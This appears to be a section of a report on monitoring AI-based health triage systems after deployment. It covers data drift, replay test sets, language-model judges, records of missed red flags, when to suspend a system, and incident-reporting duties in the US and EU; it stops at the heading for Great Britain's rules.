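*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* distinguishes three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but a given symptom still means the same thing. In label shift, a condition becomes more or less common, but patients who have it present the same way as before. In concept drift, the meaning of the inputs changes, as when a new virus makes an ordinary cough more dangerous. Monitoring the inputs can detect covariate shift and sometimes label shift, but it can't detect concept drift if the inputs look the same.

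The best evidence of an early warning comes from *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), which followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four got worse, although nobody changed the models. The table shows the two used in acute care, one predicting deterioration and the other sepsis. The calibration slope measures how well predicted risks match real ones, and is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

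| Model and measure | Before deployment | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration, AUC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Deterioration, calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis, AUC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Sepsis, calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Missing inputs and late data became more common before calibration worsened or at the same time. For example, vital signs or laboratory results were more often unavailable when the model made its prediction. In these two models, missing inputs were fairly strongly associated with worse calibration (standardised coefficients of −0.42 and −0.38). Changes in patients' demographics (−0.05 and −0.04) and the rate at which staff acknowledged or overrode alerts had almost no association with it.

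These associations come from a single organisation, with about two years of monthly figures per system. Kopanitsa does not report how often an alarm based on missing inputs would have been false, and worse calibration doesn't show how many more patients a model missed. But missing inputs can be detected immediately, whereas confirmed outcomes for the four systems took from a day to eight weeks to arrive.

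A triage service can monitor similar problems, such as failed translations, unanswered questions, messages that match no symptom, and records without a due date. These gaps are dangerous when a system treats missing information as reassuring. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in BEACON, a model that warns intensive-care staff in Bern of failing circulation or breathing. The predicted risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test increased, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, and staff at the bedside could not see this fault.

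Inputs can also drift without a loss of sensitivity. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that predicts hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than 5 million US veterans. Between 2016 and 2020, 19 inputs shifted noticeably, mostly after the pandemic began. Sensitivity stayed at about 48%, so an alarm about the inputs would not have reflected a rise in the share of missed patients.

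Precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and removing the shifted inputs from the model did not help. Most of this fall can be explained by a drop in the share of patients who were admitted or died, from 3.8% to 3.0%. At the threshold studied, the score always flags the top 10% of patients, so with fewer events to find, precision would have dropped to about 14.4% even if sensitivity had stayed the same.

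An undetected loss of performance is worse for patient safety. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), which simulated a mental-health prediction model, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while none of the monitors that worked without outcomes gave a reliable signal. A monitor that used outcomes detected the fall quickly when outcomes were available immediately. With realistic delays of months or years, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

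Whether monitoring detects a shift also depends on the length of the period being compared. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated the deployment of a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals. They looked for shifts in the model's outputs, which they could do without knowing who died. They found none when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but a rolling 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. The method found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test for heart damage, but it found shifts when another hospital changed how often it used two other blood tests. Those shifts came with a 0.12 fall in the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease.

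*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* notes that researchers have rarely studied how emergency triage data change over time or how this affects models. A triage service should therefore test its own monitor before relying on it. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026), which is not a clinical study, includes a sudden failure and a harmless change among its tests. A service could do the same by deliberately breaking a rule in a test copy of its system, then separately changing something harmless, such as punctuation. A monitor that reacts equally to both cannot distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones.

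### Running the same cases again

A shift in live signals can come from a change in the patients or in the system. A replay set can help separate the two because its cases stay the same. If fewer patients trigger the chest-pain rule this month but the replay results haven't changed, the patients or their wording probably have. If the replay results have also become less urgent, the system has probably changed.

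A service can also catch silent updates this way, such as when a company replaces the model behind a product without telling its customers. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the retrieval system, connected tools and refusal policy can change too. Replay cases should therefore pass through the whole system, starting with the patient's original words, because a case that starts from an English translation can't reveal a fault in the translation step.

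Some test cases should come from confirmed misses, including those that a nurse caught in time. Each red-flag rule needs at least two cases, one that should trigger it and one that comes close but should not. The test set also needs ordinary complaints, because a system that sends everyone to hospital would otherwise get a perfect score. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models change their recommendations when a patient's text varies in clinically irrelevant ways, so important cases should appear in several wordings and in each language that patients use.

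The test set has to include rare and atypical presentations because they may not come up in live contacts for years. A random sample of past contacts would probably miss the rare conditions, so clinicians have to write these cases or adapt them from published reports and other services. The cases should include an older patient who has sepsis without fever, and a patient with back pain who mentions bladder symptoms only if the system asks. The service should report results for these cases separately so that results for common cases don't hide them.

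The rule of three gives a rough size for the test set. If an update makes the system miss 5% of the emergencies it used to catch, a set of 60 different emergencies has about a 95% chance of including at least one that it now misses. This assumes that the cases are representative, which is doubtful for rare conditions.

The service should run the set before every change to a prompt, rule, vocabulary or model. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating all the pre-deployment tests whenever developers refine a model. The service also needs to run the set on a schedule, because a model can be updated without notice. TRACE costs less than a tenth of a US cent per query, so running 200 cases 20 times each would cost less than $4. A service can afford to do that every night, although simulated interviews would cost more.

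Replay sets become less reliable over time. Developers who see the same failures every week will fix those particular cases, so the score will improve more than the system does. Hiding some cases from the developers helps. Changes in guidelines can also make an old answer wrong, and a published case may end up in a later model's training data. Patients' language changes too. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents, notes that the gap between a static reference set and real users inevitably grows.

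Replacing cases makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. A service can keep a fixed core of cases, add recent ones every few months, and run the same version of the system on the old and new sets before switching to the new one. *Nautilus Compass* uses a similar check before accepting changes to its reference set.

### A consistent system can be consistently wrong

A language model may give different answers to the same message, so comparing one run before an update with one run after it can be misleading. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, the Duke-led study, ran 40 vignettes 20 times through each tool. The share of runs that gave a vignette's most common ESI level averaged 0.85 for the prompted tool and 1.00 for the rule-augmented tool, whose answers never varied. If the prompted tool's answers to each vignette vary between only two levels, about six to ten of the 40 vignettes would change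 level between two runs even without an update.

The tool with the statistical model always gives the same triage level for the same record, even when that level is wrong. On the 10,030 emergency records, it under-triaged more than twice as often as the prompted tool, so consistency alone does not show that a tool is safe.

Repeat runs are still useful for finding patients who get a safe recommendation on some runs but not others. If a system recommends emergency care for a stroke in 12 of 20 runs, a single replay has a 60% chance of showing no problem. The service should therefore record how often each emergency gets a disposition that is too low, as well as how much the answers vary.

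### A language model as judge

Clinicians can't read every replay answer or live conversation, so a service may want a language model to score them. The same study tested GPT-5.2 as a judge, using the clinicians' six-point scale and taking the median of seven scores. The researchers calculated rank correlations between the judge's scores and the clinicians', where 1 means both ranked the cases in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

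The correlation averaged only about 0.19 across all criteria for both tools. This average slightly overstates agreement because it uses absolute values, so negative correlations count as agreement. For the rule-augmented tool, the judge did better on the clinical criteria, with correlations of 0.31 for triage advice, 0.44 for whether the tool asked enough questions and 0.48 for diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar average correlations, so the weakness is not specific to GPT-5.2.

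Part of the problem may be that the clinicians gave the prompted tool an average of 5.75 out of 6, which leaves little variation for a judge to match. Both judges did rate the prompted tool better overall, as the clinicians had.

The correlation for triage advice rose to 0.73 when GPT-5.2 was also given reference answers from the clinicians. But the clinicians had written these answers by correcting the rule-augmented tool's output, and they had also given the scores, so GPT-5.2's scores may partly reflect how much the clinicians had corrected. A service can't practically write a reference answer for every live case, but it can write them for a replay set, where each answer remains useful for months.

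For live cases, a judge is more useful for choosing what clinicians read than for replacing them. Suppose the service sends clinicians the 10% of cases that the judge scores lowest for triage advice. If the judge's scores and clinicians' ratings have a correlation of 0.31 and both follow a bell curve, this selection would contain about 23% of the 10% that clinicians would rate worst, compared with 10% for a random selection of the same size. That gain is worthwhile, but more than three-quarters of the worst cases would still not reach clinicians, so the service also needs a random sample.

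A judge could also help detect a decline sooner. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a model's labels for many cases with human labels for a few. In a question-answering test, this shortened the average time to an alarm, and more accurate labelling models gave more precise estimates of the error rate. A triage judge that agrees only weakly with clinicians would probably help less.

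## What should the record of a red-flag miss contain?

A clinician who confirms a miss usually does not know why it happened. To find the cause and test a repair, someone who was not involved in the case must be able to reconstruct from the record what the patient wrote, what the system did with it and what happened afterwards. A note such as "missed high blood pressure in pregnancy" does not contain enough detail for this.

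### What to write down, and why

| Field | What it should hold | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's words | The original messages with their times, plus any translation | A summary or translation may already contain the error |
| Questions | Every question the system asked, and the answer | A symptom nobody asked about is different from one the patient denied |
| Context | Age, stage of pregnancy and other details the system held | Wrong details can trigger the wrong rule |
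| Flags present | The red flags reviewers found, where they found them, and when each symptom began | The system could not have caught a symptom that began after the contact |
| Flags detected | What the system extracted or mentioned | Comparison with the flags present points to the step that failed |
| Disposition | The exact advice, and the advice reviewers consider right | The gap between them is the size of the error |
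| Versions | Model, prompt, vocabulary and rules | Staff can reproduce the error and find other patients it affected |
| Clinician's action | Who read the case, when, and what they did | A person may have caught the error, or repeated it |
| Later diagnosis | The diagnosis, its date and how certain it is | A short interval makes it more likely that signs were already present |
| Harm | What the delay did to the patient, apart from the disease itself | Some patients would have had the same outcome with prompt care |
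| Discovery | Override, complaint, follow-up call, linked records, random sample or test | Misses from complaints and from random samples cannot go into one rate |
| Judgement | Each reviewer's verdict, role and knowledge of the outcome | Readers can see how firm the verdict is |

The system should automatically save the messages, questions, context, detected flags, disposition and versions for every contact, because nobody knows in advance which contacts will be misses. A service that learns of a miss six weeks later can't recover a prompt that someone has since overwritten. Alamoudi and colleagues say that AI triage may get worse over time without safeguards that include version control and audit logs. The log needs the company's exact version identifier and the date, because a product name doesn't identify the version.

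### Near misses and questions nobody asked

AHRQ's *Users’ Guide and Glossary* (2022) explains the Common Formats, the US agency's standard format for reporting diagnostic errors. It distinguishes incidents, which reach the patient whether or not they cause harm, from near misses, which do not. An unsafe condition is any circumstance that makes such an event more likely.

If TRACE, Noora Health's triage system, labels a woman's message a non-emergency and the nurse sends her to hospital anyway, that is a near miss. If a chatbot tells her to stay at home and she goes to hospital because her sister insists, that is an incident without harm, because the bad advice reached her. A gap in the rules found in testing is an unsafe condition.

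Near misses belong in the same log as misses that caused harm, because the software may have failed in the same way each time. The record of a near miss should also include what stopped the error and how long that took. If a nurse catches the error after six hours, the patient has still waited six hours. If one experienced nurse makes nearly all the catches, the service is less safe than it appears from its harm figures.

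The record should give each red flag one of four values: present, absent, asked but not answered, or never asked. Software that fills empty fields with "no" makes a flag the system never asked about look like one the patient denied. For the woman with back pain who could not pass urine, the record might show that the system never asked about her bladder, that she described the problem in a follow-up call three days later, and that it had begun before she contacted the service. A reviewer then decides whether a reasonable interview would have included the question. For back pain it would have, so this is a red-flag miss even though nothing in the conversation looks wrong. If no reasonable question would have revealed the danger, the service should record under-triage without a red-flag miss.

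### Hindsight and disagreement

AHRQ warns reviewers about hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was, and outcome bias, which makes earlier decisions look worse when the outcome is severe.

The guide gives an invented example of a 62-year-old man with diabetes and two weeks of back pain. At his first appointment he has no fever and normal vital signs, and the doctor, whose schedule is overbooked, puts off examining his legs. Six days later he goes to an emergency department with a temperature of 100.7°F (38.2°C), a clumsy left leg and reduced feeling in the foot. A junior doctor attributes his symptoms to a cold and the diabetes, but he turns out to have a spinal abscess. The guide classes the emergency visit as a missed opportunity but leaves open whether the first appointment was one too, because there is too little information to tell whether the signs were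 already present.

To limit hindsight bias, each reviewer can give two verdicts, the first based only on information the system had or could have asked for at the time, and the second after learning the diagnosis. The record should include both verdicts and the reviewer's explanation of any change. A change may be justified, for example when a follow-up call reveals a symptom the system never asked about. If reviewers often change "reasonable" to "miss" when the only new fact is the outcome, the service's earlier counts of misses were probably too high.

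Reviewers also disagree when there is no outcome to mislead them. For the 83% agreement between Noora Health's two clinicians, who had the same patient context as TRACE, Jagga and colleagues report a kappa of 0.626. This implies that the clinicians would have agreed on about 54.5% of queries by chance:

(0.83 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.626

Having the senior clinician decide the roughly 131 disputed queries is a practical way to finish a dataset, but some misses then depend on one person's opinion. TRACE missed about 28 emergencies in the test, and the paper does not state how many of those the clinicians had disagreed on.

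When two reviewers disagree about whether a case was a miss, the record should keep both labels, the reasons for each, and the name or role of whoever settled the matter. The service can then report a range. If both reviewers call 18 cases misses and only one does so for another eight, the range is 18 to 26. The AHRQ (2022) reporting form has three levels of certainty (definite, fairly certain and uncertain), and its example of a definite error is a red flag that was clearly present and missed. Repeated disagreement about the same symptom usually means that the protocol is unclear, and the clinicians have to clarify it before anyone changes the software.

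### What existing schemes lack

The AHRQ form comes closest to the record above. It has fields for the final diagnosis and its date, the information that existed at the time, how the error was discovered, the harm, and the roles of the people who contributed. The harm scale runs from none to death and includes an option for probable worsening that can't be measured, which would suit many triage delays. Reviewers can also record a failure to recognise or address urgency.

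But the form has no field for the version of a model, prompt or rule. It also starts from an error in diagnosis and counts an episode only if a treating clinician took part, so it excludes cases where a chatbot tells someone to stay at home.

The man with the spinal abscess had phoned the practice after a week of unrelenting back pain, and a scheduler had given him a first appointment the following week. That was a triage decision, and an AI system could easily make the same one. Yet AHRQ starts counting episodes at the appointment, and the form could record the wait only as a problem with access to care.

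The format is also too long for frontline staff. AHRQ does not intend them to fill in all of it and offers an optional short preliminary report instead. A triage service could similarly have the nurse write two lines, the software attach its log, and a reviewer complete the rest.

The World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety, whose framework dates from January 2009, covers safety incidents of every kind, so it is useful for comparing a triage error with, say, a medication error. Its ten classes include incident type, patient outcome, contributing factors, detection, and actions to reduce risk. However, they are too broad to distinguish a red flag the system ignored from one it never asked about, and they contain nothing specific to prompts or model updates. Alamoudi and colleagues found that few studies of AI triage systematically report incidents in line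 with the classification.

The Safer Dx instrument is a questionnaire that helps reviewers decide whether a medical record contains a diagnostic error. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* (Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) tested its 11 questions and final verdict on 389 primary care records, 129 of which contained a known error. The instrument's sensitivity was 71% and its specificity was 90%.

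That accuracy would be poor for a random audit of triage. Reviewers with the same accuracy who checked a random tenth of the hypothetical service's unflagged cases would find about seven of the 10 misses and wrongly label about 840 other cases as misses. The instrument is better suited to cases that already look suspicious. AHRQ notes that versions for a single condition, such as Safer Stroke Dx, have also given accurate results. A version for AI triage therefore seems feasible, though it would need its own test.

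The record would also need more precise questions. Dalal (2024) published a similar review form with an item on whether anyone failed to act on red flags in time. That item can't show whether an AI system never asked about the red flags, overlooked the answer or assigned too little urgency.

England's clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use their software, require a log of hazards rather than of individual patients. One entry might be "system fails to escalate severe high blood pressure in pregnancy". NHS England's supplier requirements, *Clinical Safety*, specify a log that follows each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. The version control or timestamps track changes to the log, so they don't necessarily show which model advised a given patient.

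NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* also calls for an incident log throughout a product's life, and for staff to reassess risks that emerge in use. The record of each miss should point to an entry in the hazard log, or lead to a new one if nobody had foreseen the problem.

The standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that they do not adequately address AI risks and that focus groups wanted stronger monitoring after launch. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page. For now, a service can use the AHRQ scales for harm and certainty, but it will have to add the software fields itself.

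### Two records from Noora Health

Because TRACE separates extraction from the rules, Jagga and colleagues could trace two misses to a specific step. Both came from the validation queries, which the team used to refine the system. The table presents both as miss records.

| Field | High blood pressure | Overdue pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's words, in translation | "Pregnant woman's blood pressure has increased, BP is 167" | "The operation date has passed and 9 months have been completed" |
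| Questions | None, because TRACE doesn't ask any | None, because TRACE doesn't ask any |
| Context on file | General health, no due date | Routine pregnancy care, due 2 December, third trimester |
| Flag present | Severe high blood pressure in pregnancy | Pregnancy past its due date |
| Flag detected | Severe high blood pressure, and the LLM inferred pregnancy | None, only the third trimester |
| Disposition | Non-emergency, should be emergency | Non-emergency, should be emergency |
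| Versions | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt and rule versions not published | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt and rule versions not published |
| Clinician's action, later diagnosis, harm | Not published | Not published |
| Discovery | Comparison with clinicians' labels in testing | Comparison with clinicians' labels in testing |
| Judgement | Two clinicians, with the senior one deciding if they disagreed | Two clinicians, with the senior one deciding if they disagreed |
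| Failed step | Rules: the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk | Vocabulary: no entry for an overdue pregnancy |
| Owner | Clinicians | Clinicians |
| Fix | Widen the rule to all pregnant women | Add the symptom and a rule for it |

In the blood pressure case, the clinicians are clearly the right owners, but a new rule tied to enrolment in any of the pregnancy programmes would still not cover this woman. The rule has to apply when the LLM infers pregnancy from a message, as it did from hers. If she had written only "BP is 167", TRACE would have had no sign of a pregnancy, so the record needs a second repair, which is to update her enrolment and ask for her due date. Clinicians should also check that some rule covers women who have just given birth, because severe high blood pressure can be dangerous then too.

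The overdue pregnancy is harder to assign to one team. The LLM receives the vocabulary as a reference, so adding a symptom changes the model's input, and the machine-learning team should share responsibility for the fix. TRACE also had the woman's due date on file. If 2 December had passed when she wrote, comparing the dates could have flagged her without the LLM. The published case does not include the date of her message, so readers can't tell whether this would have worked. The phrase "operation date" may refer to a planned caesarean or be a mistranslation of "due date", and only her original words could show which.

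### From the record to a repair

If the blood pressure case came up in live use, the service could take it through these steps:

1. Clinicians review the message and contact the woman if she may still be at risk. Staff then search the log for every other message in which TRACE detected severe high blood pressure but no rule fired.
2. Staff reproduce the error with the same versions and change one thing at a time to find the cause. If TRACE flags the message once they change the enrolment to high-risk pregnancy, the scope of the rule is at fault.
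3. One clinician writes the new rule, another approves it, and the rule set gets a new version number.
4. The team replays the missed message, several variants that should and should not trigger the rule, and all the labelled cases from the past.
5. The service releases the new version and keeps the old one ready in case it has to go back.
6. A few weeks later, clinicians read a sample of the new rule's flags and compare the number of false alarms with what the replay predicted. Only then does the service close the record.

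The search in step 1 would not work for the overdue pregnancy, because TRACE extracted no symptom from that message. Staff would have to look for women past their due date with no birth on record.

Fixes for false alarms need the same care. TRACE also flagged a woman who was still bleeding a month after a caesarean, and the proposed fix is to narrow the rule for prolonged bleeding. But a rule that was too narrow caused the blood pressure miss. Before releasing the change, the team should test the narrower rule on every past case in which bleeding after birth was an emergency.

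### Does a new rule need a new evaluation?

Noora Health's clinicians have added 48 rules since TRACE went into use, equal to about a fifth of the published number of rules. Jagga and colleagues present them as evidence that errors now get corrected faster. They also claim that clinicians can add rules without causing regressions (new errors in cases the system used to get right) and without running costly evaluations.

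Part of this is correct. A new rule doesn't change the LLM's prompt, so TRACE will extract the same symptoms from old messages as before, apart from the model's usual variation. And if one matching emergency rule is enough to flag a message, adding another can't turn a caught emergency into a miss.

But it can add false alarms. At 50,000 queries a month, TRACE flags about 9,350. If each of the 48 new rules wrongly flagged one extra message in 1,000, and no two rules flagged the same message, they would add 2,400 false alarms a month. Flags would rise by about a quarter, although no single rule would look like a problem.

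New rules may also cause misses. Some of TRACE's rules classify a combination as *not* an emergency, such as reduced fetal movement in the first trimester. The paper does not explain what happens when two rules conflict. If a non-emergency rule can override an emergency rule, adding one could cause TRACE to miss a real emergency.

The claim is weakest for the vocabulary. If "overdue pregnancy" is added to the list, the LLM might apply it to a woman who mentions only that the date of her scan has passed, or might stop extracting another symptom that it used to recognise. A change to the vocabulary therefore needs a test of the whole system.

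Running such a test with TRACE on all 769 labelled queries would cost about 72 US cents at the published price, not counting translation. If only a rule has changed, the service can apply the new rule set to stored extractions without calling the LLM. Clinicians have already labelled these queries, so they would need to look only at the ones whose result changed. An automatic test would also avoid most of the coordination between teams, which was a large part of the burden under the old system.

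The labelled queries may not include a case to which the new rule applies, so the service should also run the rule on the previous month's messages. This would show how many extra flags nurses would have to deal with. Clinicians could then read 50 of the extra flagged messages and judge whether flagging them is worthwhile.

Results from live use don't yet show how many misses the new rules have prevented. Jagga and colleagues report the share of flags that nurses marked as false alarms only for the whole period, not separately for before and after the rules were added. The 48 additions do show that clinicians can now act on errors themselves, which is an improvement on a prompt that nobody could safely edit.

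### Keeping the record private

A complete miss record contains the patient's own words and later diagnosis, so it can identify someone with a rare disease even without a name. Noora Health's agreements with its government partners forbid it to send patient data to commercial annotation companies, so its own clinicians have to review the data. In the United States, the national patient safety database accepts only reports that do not identify patients, providers or reporters. AHRQ warns that using its format does not by itself make a report confidential.

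A service can keep two versions of each record. The full version stays inside the service, where a few staff can use it to contact the patient and add the later diagnosis. The version for sharing leaves out names and places and replaces dates with intervals, such as "diagnosed three days later".

Removing too much from the shared record can make it useless. If the system failed to recognise "jhatkay" as a seizure, paraphrasing the message as "patient reported a seizure" removes the word that caused the error. The shared record also has to keep any context that the rules depend on. The AHRQ form records the patient's age band but not the stage of pregnancy, so it would omit a detail that many of TRACE's labels depend on.

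### When one miss should stop the system

The decision to suspend a triage system after a miss should depend mainly on whether other patients are at risk now and whether the service can protect them while the system keeps running. If every miss led to a suspension, no triage system would run for long. The severity of the outcome is a poor guide on its own, since the same fault can kill one patient and leave another unharmed.

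A single miss justifies suspension if it reveals a fault that could seriously harm other patients and the service can't tell which patients are affected. For example, the translation step might sometimes drop the word "not", or the software might attach one patient's history to another's message. Any disposition could then be wrong. The case for suspension is stronger when patients receive the advice directly, because no nurse is there to notice if it makes no sense.

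The blood pressure fault was serious but limited. Until the new rule was ready, a service could send every message about high blood pressure from a woman who might be pregnant straight to a nurse for urgent review. Going back to Noora Health's old system, which missed more than twice as many emergencies in the test, would have been far more dangerous. But if a fault appears just after an update, returning to the previous version is often the quickest way to protect patients, as long as that version doesn't have the same fault.

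A service should write its criteria for suspending the system in advance and decide what patients will get instead. A message service might have nurses read everything in order of arrival, which works only if there are enough nurses. Someone also needs the authority to stop the system at any hour without waiting for a meeting. According to NHS England, DCB0129 requires manufacturers to appoint a clinical safety officer, who would be an obvious choice. Before restarting the system, that person should confirm that the team has reproduced the fault, the repair passes the replay, and staff have looked for other patients who received the same wrong advice.

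## Who has to report a miss, and to whom?

When a service stops or repairs its triage system, it protects only its own patients. Any other services that use the same software will learn of the fault only if somebody tells the manufacturer or a regulator. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the legal duty to report falls mainly on the manufacturer. The people most likely to discover a miss, such as the patient's doctors, often have no legal duty to report it.

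Suppose a 70-year-old man describes his symptoms on his general practice's online form. He has no fever, but he is shivering and newly confused, and he has hardly passed urine since the day before. AI triage software that the practice bought from a company offers him a routine appointment in five days. Two days later an ambulance takes him to hospital with sepsis. He survives, but his kidneys never fully recover.

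| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturer, and hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| What triggers the duty | The device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so next time | The device led, or might have led, to a death or a serious deterioration in health | Same as the EU |
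| Manufacturer's deadline for this man | 30 days | 10 or 15 days | 10 or 15 days |
| Manufacturer's deadline if he had died | 30 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Recipient | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Device authority of the country where it happened | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) |

All of this applies only if the software is legally a medical device, which is hardest to determine in the United States.

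### When triage software is a device in the United States

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. The third requires it to support a health professional, and the fourth requires that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The man's form gave its advice directly to him, so this exclusion doesn't cover it. It is less clear how strictly the FDA would treat the form. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, says the FDA's January 2026 guidance still addresses only software for professionals, not tools for patients.

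If a nurse had reviewed the recommendation first, the software's status as a medical device would depend largely on whether the decision was time-critical. The FDA now says a professional may not be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently when time is short, so the software may fail the fourth criterion. The 2022 guidance put this limit under the third criterion, and the National Law Review found a passage in the new guidance that still does, possibly by oversight. Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach hasn't changed and that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

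As the man's case shows, nobody knows which requests to a general practice are routine until somebody has triaged them. A company would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that its software only sorts routine requests, which are not time-critical.

The FDA also now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options, if only one option is clinically appropriate. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* notes that the software must still meet all the other criteria. Software that predicts a time-critical event remains under FDA oversight, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A tool that gives a nurse one urgency level for a patient with possible sepsis would therefore probably not benefit from this change.

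Separate guidance, also revised in January 2026, covers low-risk wellness products, but calling a product "wellness" is not enough to avoid regulation. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that claims or functions that suggest clinical decision-making, time-critical use or a particular disease can bring even low-risk software under FDA oversight. An app that gives sleep advice is fairly unlikely to be regulated, but the same app would be much more likely to be if it told users whether their shivering needed emergency care.

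### The American reporting rules

If the software is a device, its manufacturer must report the man's injury within 30 calendar days, according to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. That period starts when any employee has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event, under eCFR's *21 CFR Part 803* (2024). An email from the practice to the company's help desk could start it, even if the person who opens the email doesn't recognise what it means. The manufacturer must also keep a file of complaints and evaluate whether each one is reportable. Complaints include any written, electronic or spoken claim that the device is unsafe or performs badly.

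The limit drops to five working days when the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, according to FindLaw's *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*. An update that made the software ignore confusion in every patient might qualify. If the software is imported, the importer must also report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA and the manufacturer. This duty covers information from any source, including unpublished scientific literature, according to eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*.

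The man's general practice can connect his sepsis to the online form, but it has no duty to report. The rules apply to hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient facilities, but exclude physicians' offices. The hospital that admitted him must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within ten working days, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. If he had died, it would have had to report to both. But the hospital has this duty only if its medical staff have information that links his illness to the software. Doctors treating sepsis have little reason to ask what an online form advised two days earlier, and even less to find out which company made it, so the hospital will probably never make the connection.

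The reporting rules also leave a gap for near misses. Suppose a nurse at the practice had noticed the man's message and sent him to hospital within the hour. Without an injury, the manufacturer would have to report the error only if it was a malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. FDA regulations define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A company that advertises a sensitivity of 90% could claim that one missed emergency in ten is within its specifications. That argument is weak if the software lacks a rule and so fails every patient with the same symptoms, but it is harder to dismiss if a language model gets the man's case right in 18 of 20 runs. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, but they can do so voluntarily.

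### European device law applies now

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. Article 87 allows 15 days in general, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and two days for a serious public health threat. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly led to such harm, or might have. The man's kidney damage clearly qualifies, and the miss the nurse caught probably does too. Countries must encourage clinicians and patients to report, and national law can require them to.

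The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second set of rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). This plainly covers software that sorts patients in an emergency department. It less certainly covers a practice's online form, which handles rashes and repeat prescriptions as well as sepsis. The form could still be high-risk, because the Act also puts AI in products such as medical devices in that category when device law requires an independent body to assess them.

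The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus removed machinery from the group of products fully subject to the Act but kept medical devices in it.

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents probably has no practical effect on AI triage before December 2027. The articles on monitoring after launch (Article 72) and serious incidents (Article 73) took effect on the general date of 2 August 2026, shown in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, because the postponement covers three sections of Chapter III and these articles are in a different chapter. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in one of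 the postponed sections. An earlier European Commission announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, gives August 2026 as the starting date.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Until then, the company can keep selling it to new customers. Replacing the language model looks like a significant change and adding one rule to a few hundred does not, but many updates fall in between. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

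### What the AI Act will add

Under the Commission's draft guidance, as Taylor Wessing (2025) describes it, companies whose AI is a medical device will report harm from a missed case of sepsis only under device law. The AI Act will require a separate report only for an infringement of fundamental rights. Failing to recognise sepsis in patients who write in a minority language might qualify, because it could amount to discrimination. A company will have to compare results between groups to notice such a pattern, since one patient's record would look like any other miss.

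The Act will make more difference to the practice, which counts as a "deployer", an organisation that uses the system. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. If the practice can't reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, it takes on the provider's reporting duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The practice's duty to inform the provider would close a gap in device law, under which the manufacturer has to report incidents but may never hear about them from the practice.

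Companies will also need a plan for monitoring their systems after launch. The Omnibus dropped the Commission's power to impose a standard template for these plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Triage companies will have more freedom to fit their plans to their products, but the plans will be harder to compare.

### Great Britain's rules since June 2025

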